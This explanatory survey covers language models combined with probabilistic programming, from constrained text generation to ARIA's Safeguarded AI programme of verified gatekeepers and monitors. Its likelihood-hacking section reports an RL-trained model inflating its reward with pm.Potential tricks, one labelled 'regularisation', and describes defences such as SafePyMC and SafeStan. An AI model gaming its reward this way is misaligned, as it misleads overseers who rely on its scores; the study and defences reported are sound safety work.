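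One of the clearest successes of Bayesian ideas in deep learning is the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the generative program and replaces the inference algorithm with a network. The program draws a random dataset from a prior and hides one of the answers, and the network learns to predict the hidden answer from the rest of the data. Training applies the same kind of score to this prediction as inference compilation does in Etalumis, so the best possible prediction is the exact Bayesian one.

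With the poll model, for example, the program would draw a share between 0 and 1, simulate some voters and hide the last vote. After three votes for the first side, the best prediction is an 80 per cent chance that the fourth will be the same, because extreme shares are rare under the flat prior. The network learns to answer 80 per cent rather than 100, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it, because that answer has the lowest average error over many simulated polls.

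TabPFN, from a group at the University of Freiburg, applies this to tables such as patient records or house prices. Its prior is a program that draws a random network of causes and effects, links the variables with random functions, adds noise and picks some of the variables as columns. The version that Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025 was trained on about 130 million tables generated this way and no real ones. A user supplies a table of up to 10,000 rows, and TabPFN predicts the missing entries without further training. On classification benchmarks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning.

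Prior Labs, a company that members of the group founded, released TabPFN-2.5 in November 2025 for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. It beat the default version of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset in its tests. It also matched a four-hour run of AutoGluon, a system that combines many models.

Unlike Etalumis, TabPFN gives only predictions. It has no importance weights to correct the network's errors, and it doesn't identify which causes produced the table. Much of its appeal is that users don't have to write a model or choose an inference algorithm, but a seismologist who wanted to add a fact about travel times would have to change the prior and retrain the network.

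## Language models that write and run probabilistic programs

TabPFN's users don't have to write a model because one broad prior covers every table. Language models can save users the same work and still give them a model specific to their problem. They can turn a description in ordinary English into a probabilistic program in seconds, a job that used to need someone who knew both the subject and the programming language. Researchers have also written probabilistic programs that call a language model to make some of their random choices.

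### Steering a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a PPL, drawing the next token is just another `sample` instruction. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, used it to enforce rules that language models often break when a prompt merely states them. One of their examples is to continue the words "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters:

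```
text = "The Fed says"
while not finished(text):
    text = text + sample(LanguageModel(text))
    require(longest_word(text) <= 5)
```

Here the language model is the prior and the rule is the observation. The posterior contains only the texts the model could have written that follow the rule, in their original proportions. Rejection sampling would eventually find them, but it would discard almost every sample, because almost any paragraph about the Federal Reserve contains a word longer than the rule allows.

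The usual shortcut is masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before each draw. Masking looks only one token ahead. Under a five-letter limit on words, it allows "mortg" even though the only natural way to continue is "mortgage". In Lew and colleagues' test, masking led to "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and similar dead ends.

Their alternative is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the method that Gen uses to track a robot. It works on several copies of the text at once:

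1. Start with, say, ten copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each copy by one token, drawn from those that the rule allows.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by the total probability that the language model had given to the allowed tokens.
4. Draw ten new copies from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear. Return to step 2 until every text is finished.

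Suppose the language model begins with "mortg" 60 per cent of the time and with "it" 40 per cent. Tokens that obey the rule get 1 per cent of its probability after "mortg" and 50 per cent after "it". Of ten copies, about six begin with "mortg" and four with "it". After the next token, the six have a total weight of 0.06 and the four have 2. The "mortg" copies now have about 3 per cent of the weight, so step 4 will usually remove them. With masking alone, 60 per cent of the texts would still begin with "mortg". In the real test, SMC produced a continuation that starts "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

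Beam search, another common method, also keeps several partial texts but looks for the single most probable one, which favours very short answers. A wide search returned "The Fed says no", a completion with a probability of only about 1 in 125,000. Every longer text was even less probable, because the remaining probability is spread over so many of them.

Lew and colleagues released a library, LLaMPPL, for writing such programs, but their paper offered demonstrations and no benchmark results. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, supplied the measurements. Their method samples texts x in proportion to

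p(x) × Φ(x)

where p is the language model's probability and Φ is the product of the scores from any number of checks. Some checks, such as a grammar, are fast enough to apply to every possible next token. Others, such as running the unfinished code, take longer, so the software applies them only to the copies it already has and adjusts their weights.

Loula and colleagues tried this on four tasks. The language model had to state the goal of a block-stacking plan in a formal language, propose drug-like molecules, write Python for data analysis, and turn questions into SQL database queries. The table shows the share of correct answers, except for molecules, where it shows a standard index of drug-likeness. The results in the last two columns are from runs with ten copies.

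| Task | Language model alone | Grammar masking | Weighting, no resampling | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of plans | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Data science | 0.21 | not used | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| SQL | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Much of the improvement comes from the checks, which give the system information that the language model lacks. In the planning task, the software simulated a correct plan and tested whether the result matched the proposed goal. Resampling added a substantial gain on three tasks but none on SQL. On those three tasks, small models with SMC did better than models more than eight times their size.

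The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but running ten copies makes the language model generate about ten times as much text. SMC also doesn't work if the model would almost never write an acceptable answer on its own.

The weights can also indicate how much to trust an answer. With full SMC, the correlation between an answer's weight and its score was about 0.8 for planning, molecules and SQL, but only 0.37 for data science, where the check detected crashes but not incorrect results.

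### Programs that make many model calls

Many applications call a language model several times, for example once to plan a piece of code and again to write it. In 2026, Baudart, Hirzel, Mandel and a colleague presented PPDL, a language for such applications (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026, *PPDL*). In 2018, the first three had found Edward and Pyro hard to use. In PPDL, every call to a language model is a random choice, and an instruction called `factor` raises or lowers the weight of the current run. Developers can switch between majority voting, importance sampling and SMC without changing the program.

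In one example, the program has to write a function for the nth centred hexagonal number, given that the tenth is 271. A language model first writes a plan, and a second call judges whether the plan is correct. The program weights the run by the probability that this judgement is "true" rather than "false". It then generates the code and adjusts the weight again for errors and warnings from a standard code checker. Four of five runs returned 1 + 3n(n + 1) or an equivalent formula, and one returned 1 + 3n(n − 1), the only formula that gives 271 for n = 10. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula, but the weighted runs gave the right one a probability of 99.99 per cent.

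That figure depends on the scores and is not a measured success rate. If the judge had scored a wrong plan above the right one, PPDL could have assigned just as much confidence to the wrong answer.

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a way to make fewer model calls. A language model asked to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime might wrongly write `return 0 + 2`. It has already calculated probabilities for the other digits it could have written instead of 0. The method keeps these probabilities and turns the digit into a random variable, so an ordinary processor can produce `return 2 + 2` and other variants without another call. A verifier then picks the best variant. This raised accuracy by up to 7 per cent with the same number of calls. The method assumes that the model would have written the rest of the program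 the same way after a different digit. This is often false, but a good verifier can discard the resulting mistakes.

In all these systems, the language model serves as the prior, so nobody has to write a model of the world. The systems reuse probabilistic programming's inference methods and its idea of conditioning a program. The older hope was for programs that describe how data are generated, and to achieve that, the language model has to write those programs.

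### A new model for every question

*From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lionel Wong and others, proposed that people understand language by translating it into a probabilistic language of thought. A language model would translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which would do the reasoning. This addressed an old weakness of Goodman and Tenenbaum's theory. Goodman's tug-of-war program, for example, could not account for an athlete having just drunk an energy drink unless someone added a line of code for it.

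The later system in Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, writes the whole program for each new situation. Its designers call it a model synthesis architecture. It reads a short story about a sports tournament and some questions, and proceeds in four stages:

1. The language model translates each observation and question into code. The code may refer to functions that don't exist yet, such as one for an athlete's strength.
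2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which.
3. It writes definitions for all the missing functions in WebPPL, the JavaScript relative of Church.
4. WebPPL runs the finished program and returns a distribution for each answer.

In the first two stages, the system generates several candidates and uses the language model to pick the best. In the third, it accepts the first program that runs. Two of the generated programs, simplified and combined in the notation of the earlier examples, contain roughly this:

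```
def pull(athlete, match):
    force = strength(athlete) * effort(athlete, match)
    if took_energy_drink(athlete, match):
        force = force * 1.3
    if hurt_shoulder_by(athlete, match):
        force = force * 0.7
    return force
```

These lines also affect the program's predictions for later matches. Suppose Ness is equally likely to be weak, with a pull of 50, or strong, with a pull of 70. If Ness beats an opponent who pulls 60, Ness must be strong. But if Ness had taken an energy drink, even a weak Ness would have pulled 65 and won, so the probability of "strong" stays at 50 per cent. The program then uses that lower estimate for every later match. Wong and colleagues call this coherence, and they argue that language models often lack it when they answer directly.

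### Comparing the programs with people

They tested the system on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The main material was 18 stories, each with eight questions about athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy, and future results. Participants gave five guesses per question so that they could express uncertainty. In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories explained how the causes worked. In the second, with 80 participants, the stories named the causes without explaining how they worked. For the third, 20 people invented new details, such as injuries and energy drinks, and another 20 judged nine stories that included those details.

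Llama-3.1-70B wrote the programs and also answered the questions directly, with and without writing out its reasoning first. Across the three experiments, the programs' answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. In the first two experiments, the model's programs also matched people's answers about as well as programs the researchers wrote by hand.

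The programs had their clearest advantage over direct answers in the third experiment, the one with the invented details. They also did better on canoe racing, which had much the same causes as tug-of-war. The canoe stories were new, whereas the widely published tug-of-war problems could have been in Llama's training data. On biathlon, programs and direct answers fitted people about equally well. When the direct answers went wrong, it was often because Llama reversed its estimate of an athlete after a single surprising loss, even though the athlete had won everything else.

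The test measured agreement with human judgements, so its results are evidence about how people think and only indirectly about accuracy. Wong and colleagues didn't compare their system with reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, so the system's advantage over direct answers may have shrunk or disappeared with current models.

The translation into code also sometimes went wrong. Some programs failed to average the rowers' speeds even though the background text specified an average. Many programs in the third experiment could not express that a shoulder injury affects later matches but not earlier ones, until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after". Slow inference was still a limitation. WebPPL used rejection sampling, which took so long that the researchers cut the number of samples in the third experiment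 from 1,000 to 500.

### Making small models write working PyMC

For data analysis, a probabilistic program has to run on real data and produce a trustworthy posterior. Small language models are poor at writing such programs. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) reports that only about 10 per cent of the PyMC programs written by models with up to 8 billion parameters ran successfully. Some errors stop the program, such as writing `sd` where PyMC expects `sigma`. Passing `sigma**2` where PyMC expects a standard deviation is harder to notice, because the program may run normally but fit a different model from the one intended.

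RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. Among other things, it checks that the distribution exists, that its parameters have the right names and allowed values, and that every variable is defined before it is used. If a check fails, the language model rewrites the statement. With this method, between 45 and 50 per cent of programs ran, compared with 21 per cent when only the grammar was checked.

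RefineStat then fits the model and applies seven diagnostics, including R-hat, effective sample size and the number of divergences. A program that passes fewer than five gets a new likelihood or a new prior. Among the programs that pass, RefineStat keeps the one that best predicts each observation from all the others. The score for this is a sum of log probabilities or densities, so higher is better:

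| Dataset | Expert's program | RefineStat, 7-billion-parameter model | BoxLM | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Growth of dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcon numbers | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
| Deaths in heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | | −35.0 |

BoxLM is an earlier system in which one copy of GPT-4 proposes programs and another criticises them. The small model did well on falcons and the simulated counts, but clearly worse than the others on surgery and dugongs. With 27 dugongs, a gap of 14 means that the expert's program gave each measurement about 1.7 times the density on average. Without RefineStat, the small model had produced no valid programs for any of the five datasets.

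These datasets are well known, and expert Stan programs for them are public, so a language model may have seen solutions in training. Rewording the prompts and changing how the data looked made little difference to RefineStat's results with Llama, which is some evidence against simple memorisation.

RefineStat checks diagnostics before it compares scores because a program can score well even when its sampling has failed. On the simulated counts, Llama without RefineStat wrote a program that scored −21.6, better than the expert's program, but its R-hat was 4.13. The chains were far from agreeing, so the score was meaningless.

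### Searching for theories by marginal likelihood

Several 2026 projects use language models to search for scientific theories expressed as probabilistic programs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that PPLs suit automated scientists because a program can represent a mechanism, infer its hidden parameters and simulate an intervention. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a working system in which a language model proposes NumPyro programs and SMC estimates the marginal likelihood of each. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) approximates the posterior over programs with a weighted set of programs written by a language model, and treats programs that behave identically as one.

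Church's designers had proposed something similar in 2008, using a random program generator as the prior. Most programs from such a generator are useless, whereas a language model mostly writes programs that a person might write.

The marginal likelihood is an attractive score because it penalises unnecessary flexibility. For three tosses of a coin, a program that assumes the coin is fair gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. A program with a flat prior on the coin's bias gives 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the other six. The flat-prior program scores higher if all three tosses agree and lower otherwise. Neither program can score well on every sequence, because its eight probabilities must add up to 1.

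### Likelihood hacking

Nothing in PyMC or Stan enforces that last condition. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, showed that a language model can learn to exploit this. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y, the program hacks the likelihood when, for some setting of its inputs,

the sum of Z(y) over all possible datasets y ≠ 1

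For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

The simplest trick is to add a density to itself. In a language that allows it, a programmer could write:

```
bias = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
for toss in tosses:
    observe(Bernoulli(bias) + Bernoulli(bias), toss)
```

The plus sign adds the two probabilities, which doubles the likelihood of every toss. For three tosses, the reported likelihood is 8 times too high, so the probabilities of the eight possible sequences add up to 8 instead of 1. The log likelihood rises by 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which takes the score for three heads from −1.39 to +0.69. The posterior for the bias doesn't change, so the program fits the data no better than before.

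Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote about 800 PyMC programs to explain sets of three coin tosses. Its reward was the log marginal likelihood, estimated by sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). A program that assigns valid probabilities to the tosses can't score above zero, because no probability exceeds 1.

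Some programs soon scored between +7 and +20, the cap the researchers had set on the reward. These programs used `pm.Potential`, a PyMC function that adds any number to the log score. Statisticians can use it legitimately, for example to encode expert knowledge that no standard distribution captures. One program added a constant of about 9.2, which multiplied the likelihood of every dataset by 10,000. Another added a bonus that grew as the coin's bias approached one half, whatever the tosses were. The bonus was labelled "regularisation", the usual name for a harmless technique.

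The language model found such tricks within the first few steps of both training runs, but they stayed rare:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs scoring above zero | 64 | 42 |

The instructions had listed `pm.Potential` among the allowed functions, so the model didn't have to discover it. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of programs from seven language models contained a suspected exploit. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can raise this reward and that a small model quickly comes across ways to cheat, but it doesn't show that the model came to cheat most of the time.

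A second experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote Stan programs for a regression, had a similar outcome. One program added its squared prediction errors to its score, so a worse fit raised the score. It scored 1,842, against an average of about −3. But training didn't make such programs common, and the model converged on a small set of programs, most of which didn't inflate their scores.

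Even rare exploits matter when a system keeps only the highest-scoring of many proposals. In the test of untrained models, the rate of suspected exploits was 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a batch of 100 proposals has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. Not every exploit raises the score, but one that does is likely to be selected.

### Languages that rule out the trick

Karwowski and colleagues, who include Staton, the source of the opening poll example, designed a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three restrictions:

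- The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
- It can't add arbitrary numbers to the score.
- It can't add densities together, though it can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

The proof follows the structure of the program. With three tosses, the program gives a probability for the first, then one for the second that may depend on the first, then one for the third that may depend on both. Whatever the first two outcomes were, the probabilities for the third add up to 1, so summing over the third toss removes it from the calculation. Summing over the second and then the first removes them in the same way, which leaves 1.

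If a program passes, its average log score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the true distribution. A higher average score therefore always means better predictions, which is what someone searching for theories wants.

The researchers applied the idea to both main statistical languages. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains a `Potential`, a custom density or an observation that doesn't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest program. The test was easy because the researchers picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, where `pm.Potential` was the main trick, and included only one honest program. SafePyMC also can't give a guarantee, since Python code can alter a model while it runs.

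SafeStan builds the restrictions into the compiler for Stan, a language that is easier to secure because it allows less. Its main drawback is that it rejects many legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan programs from public collections, 62 per cent worked unchanged or with small mechanical edits. Adding proper priors and a built-in way to write mixtures would raise this to about 80 per cent. SafeStan rejects many models in which the user has to sum over discrete unknowns by hand, as in the example of districts that belong to one of two political blocs, because Stan users normally write that sum with the instruction that SafeStan forbids.

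Karwowski and colleagues also tried safeguards during training, either a simplified version of SafeStan's checks or a second language model that judged each program. Among the programs sampled, 11 of 961 from runs without a safeguard had probabilities that didn't add up to 1, compared with none of the 638 from runs with one.

### Normalised but false

The proof assumes that the software computes the marginal likelihood correctly. It doesn't cover numerical overflow or a failure of the inference algorithm, and a language model under enough optimization pressure might learn to cause either. Even when a program doesn't exploit such errors, importance sampling with too few runs tends to underestimate the marginal likelihood, so a good theory that is hard to sample from can score lower than a worse one that is easier to sample from.

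A program can also follow every rule and still be useless. If a language model has been shown that the tosses were heads, tails, heads, it can write a program that predicts that sequence with certainty. The program's probabilities add up to 1, and it gets the highest possible score on those tosses. Scoring the program on new data reveals the problem. The formal definition of the task requires new data, but the reward in the coin experiment used the training data.

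New data don't expose every false model, because they may not include the cases that matter. NET-VISA's prior spreads a thousandth of its probability over the whole globe. Suppose a language model removed that part and rescaled the rest to sum to one, and all 8,313 events in the data came from known earthquake zones. The log-likelihood would rise by about 0.001 per event, or 8.3 in total, so the data would be about 4,000 times as likely under the new prior. But the new prior would give a nuclear test outside those zones a probability of zero. Anyone using such programs as safety models for AI would face the same problem, because the data may not include the accidents they most want to prevent.

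## Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed using explicit world models, including probabilistic programs, to decide what AI systems may safely do. They argued that an AI system in a safety-critical role should come with a mathematical guarantee, just as engineers have to show that an aircraft meets a stated level of risk. The group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell and Josh Tenenbaum, who both gave keynotes at the 2012 workshop on probabilistic programming. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that began with the same idea.

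Developers now rely mainly on testing, which can uncover dangerous behaviour but can't show that none is left. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent a decade.

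### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components besides the AI. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, and produces a proof or a numerical bound.

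Suppose an AI controls a pump draining a flooded tunnel. In the world model, the water rises 1 centimetre each hour with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls 1 centimetre. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the water ever rises 10 centimetres above its starting level, where it would reach the electrical equipment.

Running the model many times would only estimate this chance. A verifier can instead use a certificate, a formula that makes the proof easy to check. Here the certificate is

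V(h) = 2^(h − 10)

where h is the height of the water above its starting level, in centimetres. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the water reaches the equipment. It doubles when the water rises and halves when it falls, so its average value an hour later is

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × ½V = V

If a quantity is never negative and doesn't grow on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. The starting value here is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the controller meets the specification. Anyone can check this in a minute without knowing how the formula was found.

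But the guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the water actually rises with probability 0.4, the proof is still valid, but the true risk is about 1 in 58. The proposal therefore requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, which gives no guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read. The samplers in most PPLs fit level 6, because they are certain to converge on the right answer only if they run for ever. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each simulated run, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 runs contain none. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can also bound how much it might have missed after a finite amount of computation.

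### Levels of world model

The proposal also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
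| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A simplification is sound if it allows every outcome that the detailed physics allows. For a cup that falls off a table, "it lands within two seconds" is sound, but "it lands after exactly 0.4 seconds" is not, because tables differ in height. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a sorting program always returning its list in order.

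Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models and cite BLOG and 3DP3 among their examples. They put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems inconsistent with their own definitions. NET-VISA, for example, takes its travel times from standard tables and its detection probabilities from data, and nobody has derived either from the laws of physics. A hand-written program that experts have checked line by line fits level 3.

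Dalrymple and colleagues place programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The sports programs of Wong and colleagues would reach level 2 at most, because their system accepted the first program that ran. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty with machine-written models. Likelihood hacking is another difficulty, since a program can get a high score without predicting anything well.

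One system can combine several levels, for example a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what a guarantee is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the AI is safe in the real world is then at least

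(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. A model that is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step therefore supports only 37 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps. A better proof wouldn't raise the figure, because the formula already assumes a perfect proof. To reach 99 per cent, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so 99 per cent confidence over one day would require an ε of about 1 in 8.6 million.

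The formula gives a lower bound, and actual safety may be much better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident and errors may share a cause. If the only doubt is about one assumption that is either true at every step or false at every step, 1,000 steps are no riskier than one. But the error rate can grow over time, because powerful AI is likely to create situations that the model's designers never saw.

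Estimating ε is harder. Being 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error, under the same conditions as in actual use. So the proposal still depends on testing, though of the world model instead of the AI. That may be easier, since a model can be much simpler than the AI that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

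They also suggest shorter guarantees and monitoring. With an ε of 0.001, a ten-step guarantee has a 99 per cent chance of holding, and the operators can then renew it. The risks still add up over many renewals unless someone checks the model against new data in between. A monitor can make these checks continuously and hand control to a simpler backup system when the observations stop fitting the model. Monitoring works best for large errors. In the tunnel, it would take about 450 hours of data to distinguish a 0.4 chance of the water rising from a 1/3 chance by three standard errors. By then the water would usually have reached the equipment or fallen far below it.

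### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, was also the first director of ARIA's programme. The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, along with a specification of what counts as safe. People audit both.
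2. Developers train a neural network to control the grid in a way that makes its behaviour easy to verify.
3. Other AI systems search for a proof that the network meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. Once the network is in use, a monitor watches for data that don't fit the model, and a backup controller can take over.

The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning for the gatekeeper, and applications. Dalrymple hoped to show that a system built this way could outperform existing operations in at least one field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials.

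The larger aim was an agreement among rival countries and companies to use advanced AI only with such guarantees. Dalrymple argued that they might agree if the approach could make the world safe from rogue AI within about 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications. One Oxford team planned to use probabilistic models and PRISM, an established verification tool, to check AI that manages business processes. ARIA also invited bids, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant to carry out all the machine learning work.

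### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop, which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

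ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications in fields such as energy. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that this was false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), redirects the £18 million to the tools and says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

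In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) explains that AI can now find security holes faster than defenders can patch them, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of holes at once. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In each eight-week work cycle, independent experts try to break what the teams have built.

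Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme that produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter. Expert attackers failed to break the software. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led both HACMS and PPAML, DARPA's programme to help non-experts build machine-learning systems.

This is much narrower than the original plan. Proving that an Android component is secure requires a model of the device and of what an attacker can do, but not of the electricity grid or an epidemic.

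### A common substrate for many modelling languages

The theoretical part of the programme still aims to describe the wider world, and it keeps much of probabilistic programming. Ammann wants models to be able to include random events and to express both Bayesian uncertainty, in which every possibility has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, in which some possibilities have no assigned probability.

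Suppose the tunnel's engineers don't know how often the water rises. If they think that 1/3 and 0.4 are equally likely, they can average the two risks and get about 1 in 109. If they have no basis for such probabilities, they might say only that the chance of rising is never above 0.4. In the notation of the earlier examples, with one new instruction, this becomes:

```
while level > empty:
    rise = choose(0, 0.4)            # anything in this range
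    if sample(Bernoulli(rise)):
        level = level + 1
    else:
        level = level - 1
```

Because `choose` assigns no probabilities, the program defines a set of distributions instead of one, and the verifier has to find a bound that holds for all of them. The certificate (3/2)^(h − 10) provides such a bound. It doesn't grow on average for any value of `rise` up to 0.4, so the risk is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58, even if `rise` changes every hour.

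Swapping a `sample` line with a `choose` line can change a program's answer, whereas swapping two unrelated `sample` lines, as in an ordinary probabilistic program, never does. If `sample` tosses a coin and `choose` is an opponent's call, the opponent is right half the time when calling before the toss, but can be right every time when calling after seeing the coin. Dalrymple's original thesis lists this dependence on order among its open questions and calls it "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming".

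Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton proposed a solution in *Compositional Imprecise Probability* (2024). They name each Knightian choice and treat it as a fixed unknown, whose value can't depend on random draws elsewhere in the program. Staton, the source of the opening poll example, leads one of ARIA's theory projects.

Even with this addition, probabilistic programs are only one item on Dalrymple's list of languages to unify. The others include differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, which are diagrams of how resources move between the states of a system. An electricity grid could involve several of these, since engineers describe its currents with differential equations, its switches with discrete states and the demand for power with probabilities. Its controller may also be a neural network. Ammann argues that using only one language would limit what the programme could later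 cover.

A universal PPL could approximate all of these, but that would help more with simulation than with proof. Methods for proving that a system is stable often rely on the form of its equations, just as fast samplers rely on the dependencies between parts of a model. Translating the equations into general code could hide that form.

Dalrymple also drew on Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building in human ideas of how the world works. He therefore wanted a framework in which people and AI systems could write and connect lists of the kinds of things that exist, instead of a single list fixed by the programme. A lockdown in a model of an epidemic would then change demand in a model of the grid.

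Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this goal to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. But unlike a database, which can answer any ordinary query exactly, a language that can express every model will include many that nobody can verify.

### What the funded teams have delivered

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and lists 15 as active and seven as closed. According to ARIA, they should together produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Several projects deal directly with probabilistic programs or the mathematics behind them, including Staton's, for which the University of Oxford reports funding of £682,000.

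Some individual results have appeared, including *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, published in April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a project. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that keeps falling as a system runs, which shows that the system settles down. The paper is about building such a function for a whole system from functions for its parts, because large systems are too complex to verify in one piece.

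ARIA highlights SAILS, one of the applications teams, which works on supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. No controller with the planned kind of safety guarantee appears to be in operation yet, and no results from the eight security projects appear to be public.

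### Checking code and checking a world model

Critics have long doubted that such proofs are feasible for large systems. The classic method, model checking, examines every state that a system can reach. A grid with 300 switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding a certificate avoids this enumeration but has traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Ammann says that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

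Dalrymple and colleagues replied in 2024 that AI could do most of this work. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a program of a few hundred lines can check its proofs. For software, they have been largely right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes similar work by other companies. For example, an AI agent from Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

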